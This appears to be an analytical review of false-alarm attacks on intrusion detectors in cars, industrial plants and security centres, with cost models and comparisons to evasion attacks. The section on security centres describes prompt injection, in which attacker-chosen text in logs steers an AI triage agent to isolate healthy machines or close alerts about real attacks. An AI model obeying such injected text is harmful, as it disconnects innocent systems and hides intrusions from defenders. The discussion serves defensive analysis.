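The filters already offer some protection against false alarms. One passes events on only when their number reaches a threshold within a set time. Hossain and Moriano's decision tree produces roughly four false alarms a second. If these were independent, they would reach a threshold of 10 a second about 29 times an hour, but a threshold of 20 only about once in 27,000 hours of driving. Real false alarms probably cluster, so they would reach both thresholds more often than this.

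An attacker could still reach 20 alarms a second. That would take about 23 altered frames in one second at Aloraini and Javed's highest induced rate, but about 1,100, more than half of the traffic on the bus, at Hossain and Moriano's. The higher threshold would also cause the manager to discard a real attack that set off only 15 alarms a second.

A manufacturer that wants the car to react can add the response itself. Since November 2024, AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager for Adaptive Platform* (2025), which covers the more powerful computers in a car, has allowed an on-board application to receive events that pass the filters. It defines how the application receives an event but not what the application should do next.

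It also has the manager send only a limited number of events to the reporting unit in a given period and drop the rest. A flood of false alarms could therefore use up the allowance and keep a real event from reaching the security operations centre. The car might still store a copy, but nobody would see it until someone read the car's memory. This consequence is an inference, though it follows fairly directly from the rule.

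Research papers describe current practice much as the standards do. *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) says that current systems send information about an attack to the manufacturer's vehicle security operations centre, which analyses it before deciding on a response. It cites a warning from the EU's cybersecurity agency that responding to a serious attack could take days or even weeks. *Advanced IDPS Architecture for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kalli Valappil, Vogel and colleagues, 2024) adds that AUTOSAR's manager can't confirm that there is an intruder. Two of this second paper's four authors work for Bosch, a major supplier of control units. The other two also co-wrote *REACT*, so the papers are not fully independent.

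### Could a false alarm endanger a driver?

Aloraini and Javed warn that false alarms could lead a vehicle to respond inappropriately, "resulting in life-threatening situations", financial damage and legal liability. For that to happen, the altered frames must get onto the bus, the detector must flag enough of them to pass any filters, a program must act on the alarm without waiting for a person, and the action must be dangerous at that moment. Their experiment covers only the detector's output.

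A car that does only what the AUTOSAR standard describes takes no action on the alarm, so the immediate result is a log entry or a report to an analyst. Some manufacturers may have added their own automatic responses, which a public standard wouldn't show. The warning therefore rests on argument, and it applies to cars with an automatic response that can affect driving.

Hamad and colleagues built a prototype, REACT, that automatically chooses among 33 responses to an attack, ranging from no action to restarting a unit, isolating it or putting the system into a safe mode. The detector supplies the attack's source, target and result. REACT then rates the attack's effect on safety, finances, operation and privacy at 0, 1, 10 or 100 each, and adds a fifth rating for circumstances such as speed, road conditions and nearby objects. It weighs these ratings against the benefits and drawbacks of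 each response. Even the slowest selection method took 30 milliseconds on average.

The argument for responding without human approval is speed. A car at 108 km/h travels 90 centimetres in 30 milliseconds and 1.8 kilometres in a minute, so an analyst can't approve a response to an attack on the brakes in time.

But REACT depends on what the detector reports. A CAN frame doesn't prove who sent it, so the detector may identify the wrong source, and isolating that source would disconnect a unit that didn't send the frame. An attacker would also do better to imitate an attack on the brakes than one on the radio, because a high safety rating justifies a stronger response. Weighing the drawbacks of each response could stop REACT from isolating the steering at speed, though. Hamad and colleagues evaluated it on two attack scenarios, which don't show how it would handle a false alarm.

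Kalli Valappil and colleagues propose more checks before the system reacts. Their design combines events from the network, software and cryptographic hardware, and looks for patterns that suggest an intrusion. It then assesses how severe the intrusion is and suggests a reaction that depends on how important the unit is to safety. Altered CAN frames alone might not match any patterns, because they would produce only network events.

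However, the design also lets control units share their status. A unit that learns another is compromised can stop trusting the other's data and switch to a reduced mode of operation. One wrong confirmation could therefore affect several units. Kalli Valappil and colleagues leave the severity step to future work, so both the benefit and the risk are still theoretical.

### What the guidance for industrial plants recommends

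Factories, power stations and water works use operational technology (OT), the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Most guidance for these systems favours detection that only watches the traffic. OT Security Notes (2026) warns that false positives can disrupt operations and that active blocking needs careful consideration. O'Reilly's *Why not intrusion prevention?*, an extract from a practitioner's book, is stricter and advises against any automatic blocking in the industrial part of the network.

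MITRE's *Network Intrusion Prevention* (2019, last revised September 2026) recommends using signatures to block traffic at network boundaries, as long as this doesn't disrupt real-time communications that control equipment or keep it safe. This is a sensible compromise, because a false alarm at the boundary might cut off a remote engineer but would not interrupt communication between controllers. Blocking at the boundary offers no protection against an intruder who is already inside the network.

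All of this is advice about what blocking could do, and it doesn't show that a deliberate false alarm has ever stopped a plant.

Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed recommendations in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, written for the US standards institute NIST. They include blocking systems among the monitoring tools a plant could consider, but want people who know the plant to help interpret the alerts. Some activity that looks like an intrusion elsewhere is normal in a plant, and someone who knows the plant's usual state can tell a passing fault from an attack. They also recommend testing sensors away from the plant first, then running them in a learning mode on real traffic.

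To reduce false alarms, Stouffer and colleagues suggest basing alert thresholds on the normal behaviour of the plant's traffic, staff and equipment. This should work well against accidental alarms, since industrial traffic is fairly regular. It may not help against deliberate ones, because a padded message stands out more against regular traffic.

Passive detection doesn't rule out a false shutdown either, because a person can order one. Stouffer and colleagues note that dealing with an incident may involve stopping a process or disconnecting communications. They suggest that remote sites without permanent staff may need to be designed so that this can be done from a distance. They also point out that a plant may depend on the office network for business software, so an incident there can lead to a plant shutdown. A convincing false alarm on the office network could then stop production without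 any detector in the plant raising an alert.

In NIST's general guide to intrusion detectors, which covers a wider range of networks, Scarfone and Mell explain that many organisations accept more false positives to catch more attacks. That is reasonable when an analyst checks each alert, but if the same detector blocks traffic automatically, every extra false positive interrupts harmless traffic. An organisation that switches on automatic blocking should choose a new threshold instead of keeping the one that suited its analysts.

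Scarfone and Mell's guide is nearly twenty years old. According to its page on the guide, NIST published a draft revision in 2012 but never finished it, and had retired the draft by July 2022 because the comments on it no longer fitted current technology or threats.

### Security centres and AI agents

Security operations centres have more reason than plants to respond automatically, because they handle far more alerts and a wrong block rarely damages equipment. At the Illinois centre that Yang and colleagues studied, software following fixed procedures already handled nearly half of the alerts, in some cases by blocking the sender.

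An AI agent here is a program built on a language model that can look up evidence about an alert and choose an action. That could make it better than a fixed rule at recognising false alarms. For example, it might identify a padded sensor message from its text as an ordinary temperature reading followed by blanks, and close the alert. A blocking rule whose only input is the label "file upload" cannot do this.

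False evidence can still mislead an agent. If a log records a forged source address, an agent that relies on the log will investigate the wrong machine, as the hosting companies did with the Tor relays. Checking more sources doesn't help if they all derive from the same forged packets.

Unlike a signature-based detector, an agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a language model treats text it reads as an instruction. Logs contain text that outsiders choose, such as the address of a web page they request or the name they type at a login. An attacker could use this text to steer the agent towards isolating a healthy machine or closing an alert about a real attack. These risks are inferred here from how the agents work, and their severity depends on the agent.

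Even a small error rate would matter at this scale. If an agent handled all of the roughly 13,800 alerts a day that the Illinois centre's software left for people, and wrongly isolated a machine in 0.1% of cases, it would disconnect about 14 machines a day by mistake.

Even that error rate would cover only ordinary alerts. As with the detectors themselves, it would not measure how often the agent is wrong when someone has forged the evidence. A useful test would give the agent both ordinary and manipulated alerts, and report wrong isolations separately from missed attacks. It would also state what the agent had permission to do, because an analyst can correct a bad summary before it does any harm but can reverse an isolation only after it has happened.

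### Safeguards and what they cost

The most obvious safeguard is to require independent confirmation before acting, but a second detector may not provide it. All four of Ahsan and Liu's detectors would still have agreed on a false alarm for 80% of the padded messages. Confirmation needs to come from a different kind of evidence, such as a completed handshake, a log on the machine that received the traffic or a physical measurement. Requiring it also means that the system responds to fewer real attacks. If the detector catches 99% of attacks and the second source confirms 90% of those, the system responds to 89% of attacks.

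An operator can also list protected addresses that no program may block, such as name servers and safety controllers. This prevents some of the worst outcomes of a forged source address. But programs also can't block an intruder who takes over one of those machines or forges its address. Still raising alerts about the protected machines limits that risk.

A cap on actions per hour limits the damage from a large attack. If 500 captured sensors all set off alarms, a program without a cap might isolate every one of them within minutes, whereas a cap of five an hour would leave at least 495 connected after the first hour. But an attacker can use up the five actions on decoys just before the real intrusion, so the program should call a person when it reaches the cap.

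If blocks expire automatically after a set time, a mistaken block doesn't last until someone notices it. But a persistent attacker can keep renewing the block, as with the censorship equipment. If each block lasts ten minutes, one successful false alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, would keep a machine offline permanently. Expiry also lets a real intruder try again after ten minutes. Requiring a person to approve a second block on the same machine would prevent endless renewal, but it wouldn't prevent a real intruder's second attempt.

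Human approval is the strongest check on a single mistaken action, provided the person has better evidence than the program. Its main drawback is delay, which grows with the analysts' queue. An attacker can lengthen that queue by provoking more requests for approval, and a tired analyst may start approving them without looking closely. Staged response makes the delay less harmful by taking a minor, reversible step immediately and leaving the more disruptive one to a person.

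### A hypothetical plant

Suppose a plant pumps solvent into a tank, and its detector reports that someone is sending commands to the pump's controller. Stopping the process would spoil $50,000 worth of product. The operator on call needs 20 minutes to check whether the alarm is real, but an intruder would need only 12 minutes to overfill the tank, which would cause $2 million in damage.

Waiting for the operator to compare the reading with a separate gauge saves the plant $50,000 if the alarm is false. But if the alarm is real, the tank overflows eight minutes before the operator finishes checking.

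A staged response could freeze the pump's settings, so that the process continues but nobody can change it remotely until the operator has checked. Assume that this costs $500 per alarm in lost work and stops four out of five real intruders. The fifth already controls the pump's controller, so the freeze has no effect. With one real intrusion a year, and ignoring the operator's time, the expected annual costs are:

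| Response | 10 alarms a year, one real | 100 alarms a year, one real |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process immediately | $500,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Wait for the operator | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Freeze the settings, then wait | $405,000 | $450,000 |

With 10 alarms a year, stopping immediately costs a quarter as much as waiting for the operator's approval. If an attacker adds 90 false alarms, waiting becomes cheaper. An owner who responds by requiring approval saves money on the false alarms but gives the next real intruder, who may be the same attacker, 20 minutes. The annual cost is still four times what it was before the false alarms began.

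If stopping costs $50,000 and waiting during a real attack costs $2 million, stopping immediately is cheaper only when more than 2.5% of alarms are real. An attacker can push the share of real alarms below that level by triggering false ones, without having to hide anything.

Freezing the settings costs nearly the same in both columns because each false alarm costs little. This result depends on how many intruders freezing stops. If it stopped only three in five, it would cost $805,000 with 10 alarms a year, and an immediate stop would be better.

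Comparing costs in dollars is also inadequate if an overflow could injure someone. The plant would then need protection that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the solvent reaches a fixed level. The switch responds to the solvent level, so a false alarm on the network can't trigger it, and it works without waiting for an operator.

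## Whether false-alarm attacks matter more than attacks with a harmful payload

The claim that false-alarm attacks matter more than attacks with a harmful payload can mean that researchers neglect them, that they are easier to carry out, or that they do more damage. Machine-learning researchers have largely neglected them. Whether they are easier depends on the detector and the access the attacker already has. A single false alarm usually does much less damage than a successful intrusion, but false alarms can do more if they trigger a disruptive automatic response or if the attacker can easily repeat them.

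### How neglected they are

Aloraini and Javed list eleven earlier studies of adversarial attacks on intrusion detectors, all of which made malicious traffic look normal. Their own experiment made harmless traffic look like various attacks, and as far as they knew, nobody had tested a learned detector this way before.

Five years earlier, Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) had done something similar in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, testing the Kitsune detector for both false alarms and missed attacks. The 61 studies reviewed in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) may include other exceptions. One targeted both the "integrity and availability" of a traffic classifier, and attacks on availability usually mean false alarms. Another blended a flow with one from a class the attacker chose,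 which could presumably make a harmless flow look malicious. The review gives only overall accuracy or success rates for these two, so it is unclear how many false alarms either caused.

Otherwise, Alatwi and Morisset describe the threat as malicious traffic that evades detection. They also leave out industrial control systems, where an automatic response could be especially damaging. *SoK* (2023), a review of 98 publications, defines adversarial examples as variations of cyber-attacks, which excludes altered harmless traffic.

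Most recent papers assume an attacker who wants to get malicious traffic past a detector. Examples are Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*; You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *PLAA*; and *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*. Even Ahmad and Ahmed, who aim to reduce false alarms, assume an adversary who only wants to avoid being flagged. The exceptions in 2026 are Ahsan and Liu's sensor experiment and Hossain and Moriano's comparison of false alarms and missed attacks in vehicles.

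Researchers have therefore neglected false-alarm attacks on learned detectors, although security researchers were provoking false alarms from signature-based detectors by 2001. They may have studied evasion more because it is the bigger problem, so the neglect isn't evidence that false-alarm attacks are important. It does mean that estimates of how often these attacks succeed rest on very few experiments.

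### Whether they are easier

False-alarm attacks are arguably easier to carry out because the attacker needs no exploit and can send legitimate traffic. Aloraini and Javed write that false alarms can cause harm "without an actual attack payload".

An evasion attacker has to keep the attack working. *SoK* gives the example of Slowloris, which ties up a web server by holding many connections open. The attacker sends a packet on each connection every 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that is silent for more than 30 seconds. If the attacker stretches the longest gap to 32 seconds, the flow may fool the detector, but the server closes the connection and the attack fails. Other attacks have different constraints. According to You and colleagues, password guessing has to stay fast, and a slow attack on a web server has to stay slow.

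These constraints make evasion harder, but it can still succeed often. You et al. report an average evasion rate of 92.78% on public datasets while preserving what each attack needs to work. The same simple changes can also either hide an attack or cause a false alarm. Debicha et al. suggest adding 20 bytes of padding to a 500-byte packet to hide an attack, while Ahsan and Liu use padding to cause an alarm.

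The attackers in the false-alarm experiments also start with more access, since they are already on the car's internal network or control a factory sensor. In the evasion study by Debicha and colleagues, the attacker is outside the network and trains a substitute detector on an imitation of that network. In the study by You and colleagues, the attacker can see the detector's verdicts but doesn't know its features or structure.

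Instead of raising false alarms, someone who controls a factory sensor could send false readings, look for other machines to break into, or search for data to steal or hold to ransom. An attacker on a car's network could forge a speed reading instead of hoping that a detector responds badly to a harmless frame. It helps these attackers little that a false-alarm attack needs no exploit, because they have already done the hard part, which is gaining access.

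This objection is weaker for attackers who copy a signature or forge an address. They don't need to control a machine at the target, so they have fewer profitable alternatives to causing false alarms. The attacker in the Tor case, for example, got relays disconnected without breaking into them.

The size of the change an attacker needs also depends on the detector. Kitsune learns only from normal traffic, then scores new traffic by how poorly it fits what it has learnt. Its designers set the alarm threshold at or above the highest score in the training data. If that threshold is close to the scores of normal traffic and far below those of most attacks, causing a false alarm should take a smaller change than evading detection.

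Clements and colleagues found this pattern when they altered Kitsune's features directly. All four of their methods turned every one of 1,000 harmless samples into a false alarm. When they tried to hide attacks instead, two methods worked every time, one worked 4% of the time, and one never worked. The method that changed the fewest features needed to alter an average of 1.2 out of about 100 to cause a false alarm, but 8.7 to hide an attack.

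The paper labels its tests on harmless samples "integrity" attacks but elsewhere defines that term as hiding malicious traffic, so there is some doubt about which results belong to which kind of attack. The description of the samples and the explanation of the results both suggest that the label is wrong. If the description is wrong instead, the conclusion reverses.

The changes were also much larger than the number of altered features suggests. Kitsune scales each feature so that its values in the training data run from 0 to 1. The method that changed 1.2 features moved the most altered one by an average of about 4.5, several times its range in training. Clements and colleagues didn't check whether anyone could send such traffic.

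Hossain and Moriano's vehicle detectors, trained on labelled attacks as well as normal traffic, showed the opposite pattern. These results therefore don't establish which kind of attack is easier in general.

### Comparing the damage

The expected loss from one attempt is the chance of success multiplied by the loss if it succeeds. In a hypothetical company, a false alarm succeeds 80% of the time and costs $5,000 in investigation and interrupted work. An evasion succeeds 30% of the time and leads to a theft that costs $200,000:

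| Attack | Chance of success | Loss if it succeeds | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, limited response | 80% | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Evasion | 30% | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| False alarm, automatic shutdown | 80% | $250,000 | $200,000 |

When the response to a false alarm is limited, fifteen false-alarm attempts do as much expected damage as one evasion attempt. If a false alarm shuts down a production line at a cost of $250,000, one false-alarm attempt does more than three times the expected damage of an evasion attempt. The expected damage is equal when the response costs $75,000, since 80% of that is $60,000, the expected damage of an evasion attempt.

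Repetition can also reverse the ranking. If the attacker can easily send sixteen forged requests, each of which would block a different customer, the expected loss is $64,000. But repeated attempts against the same target may do less damage each time, because a machine that is already blocked can't be blocked again and analysts start to recognise the alarm. If each attempt does 10% less damage than the one before, the total can never exceed $4,000 / 0.1 = $40,000. For the total to exceed the expected loss from one evasion attempt, each false-alarm attempt must do at least about 93% as much damage as the previous one.

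Evasion attackers can also try again. With three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 66%, and the expected loss rises to $131,400 if only the first success causes a loss. But a failed attempt may expose the attacker and prevent further attempts. Comparing whole campaigns is therefore fairer than comparing single attempts, but it requires knowing how defenders respond to failed attempts.

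An attack counts as a success only if the loss happens. Ahsan and Liu's lowest rate, 80%, is the share of messages that one detector flagged, not the share that led to a costly response. If a program or a person acted on only a quarter of those alarms, the chance of success would be 20%, the expected loss would be $1,000, and it would take sixty false-alarm attacks to equal the expected loss from one evasion.

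The same caution applies to intrusions. *SoK* cites an average cost of $4.35 million for a data breach in 2022. Multiplying this by an evasion rate of 30% gives $1.3 million per attempt, but not every attack that evades the detector leads to a breach. If one in ten did, the expected loss would be $130,500 per attempt, about the same as 33 false-alarm attempts at $4,000 each.

These figures also measure the victim's losses, not the attacker's gains. An attacker can sell stolen data or collect a ransom, but earns nothing from stopping a production line unless someone pays them to cause disruption or they can extort the owner. A more damaging attack may therefore be rarer.

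### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, and found no attacks that used adversarial examples. They then studied about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

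One argument is that a real attacker chooses the way to reach a goal that takes the least effort. Researchers often measure effort by how many times an attacker queries the detector, but this leaves out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

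On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector in a real attack. It describes simple changes made without knowledge of the model as more practical, but it relies on the earlier research for this and adds no new incident data.

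This evidence weakens the case for the calculated attacks in the vehicle experiments, whether they hide attacks or cause false alarms, but not the case for padding messages, copying signatures or forging addresses, which are all simple. Like most of the phishing pages Apruzzese and colleagues studied, the padded messages were unlike the training data.

Even an easy attack happens only if someone has a reason to carry it out. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks on machine learning, mainly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to do the same in practice. The same doubt applies to the experiments on cars and factory sensors. The forged traffic that implicated Tor relays and US banks shows that some people want to get innocent machines blocked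 or reported, but neither case had an obvious financial motive.

Incident records may also undercount false-alarm attacks. A theft or ransom demand gives the victim a reason to look for an intruder, while a successful false alarm may look like a faulty detector. Ahmad and Ahmed write that most observed malicious traffic belongs to known families of attack. But false-alarm traffic may never be counted as malicious, because an analyst who examines it will probably label it harmless. The lack of recorded cases is therefore only weak evidence that the attacks are rare. Without a reliable count, nobody can tell whether false-alarm attacks or intrusions cost more in a year.

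### False alarms as cover for an intrusion

An attacker can combine the two, using false alarms to make a harmful attack more likely to succeed. Suppose an undisguised intrusion would cost $200,000 if nobody stopped it. The detector catches it 99% of the time, and analysts normally act on the alert in time in 90% of cases. The intrusion then succeeds 10.9% of the time, for an expected loss of $21,800. If a flood of false alarms halves the time analysts have available, and they act in time in only 50% of cases, the intrusion succeeds 50.5% of the time and the expected loss rises to $101,000.

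The false alarms add $79,200, even if they cost almost nothing by themselves. In this example, the attacker does more damage by distracting the analysts than by evading the detector 30% of the time. The harm still comes from the intrusion, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two attacks caused it.

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, model this kind of distraction. In their model, real attacks and feints both trigger alerts, and an analyst judges each alert more accurately when given more time. Without help, the analyst has to abandon each alert when the next one arrives. Huang and Zhu propose highlighting only one alert in every two, three or more and leaving the rest uninspected, so that the analyst can finish the highlighted ones.

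Suppose an alert arrives every five minutes, and an analyst recognises 90% of real attacks with at least 12 minutes per alert but only 10% with less. Inspecting every alert catches 10% of real attacks. Inspecting every third alert gives the analyst 15 minutes for each and catches a third of 90%, or 30%. Inspecting every fourth catches only 22.5%, because the extra time no longer improves accuracy. Huang and Zhu likewise find that a certain amount of deliberate inattention minimises the risk.

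Their results come from a model with assumed probabilities, not from a real flood of alerts. The model also gives each alert a fixed chance of being a feint, but a real attacker could time the intrusion for the busiest moment. A follow-up, *RADAMS* (2021), treats limited attention as an innate weakness that short-term training can't remove, which suggests that telling analysts to be more careful won't help much.

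AI agents don't get tired, and recent tests suggest that they can investigate an attack despite misleading activity. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent designs on 74 types of attack in simulated companies. The companies' records also contained harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as late-night work and logins by travelling employees. The agents found 82% to 88% of the addresses and other indicators from the attacks. When the researchers tripled this misleading activity for one design at one company, the share found fell only from 88% to 87%.

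This is encouraging, but each investigation began with an alert about the real attack. The agents never had to pick that alert out of thousands of false ones, which is the task a flood makes harder. Also, between 28% and 39% of the indicators they reported did not belong to the attack, so a program that blocked all of them would have blocked innocent addresses.

Forged evidence can make an AI system that investigates intrusions less accurate. In a test of *HunterAgent* (2026), which reconstructs an intruder's steps, the attacker knew how the system worked and added fake network records equal to 5% of a machine's daily total. Precision fell by 8.7 percentage points, although checking the records against other evidence reduced the effect.

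### The shared threshold

False alarms and missed attacks are also linked through the detector's alert threshold. Clements and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 20 on Kitsune. Across the middle of that range, neither error rate changed much, so an owner could raise the threshold slightly without missing many more attacks. Minimising either error sharply increased the other, and at a threshold of 20 the detector missed every attack. A small increase in the threshold may not stop a determined attacker, who can alter the traffic a little more to reach it.

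A large increase in false alarms can force a company to weigh their cost against the cost of missed attacks. Suppose a company faces 100 real attacks a year, each of which costs $200,000 if the detector misses it. Raising the detector's threshold to reduce false alarms lowers the detection rate from 99% to 90%, so nine more attacks get through, costing $1.8 million. If each false alarm costs $5,000, the change is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 360 of them a year. Retraining might avoid the need for a higher threshold, but in Ahsan and Liu's experiment the retrained detectors labelled some real attacks less accurately.

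If an attacker can cause 400 false alarms a year that the higher threshold would prevent, that threshold becomes the cheaper choice for the company. But with the higher threshold, the detector is ten times as likely to miss an intrusion the attacker attempts later.
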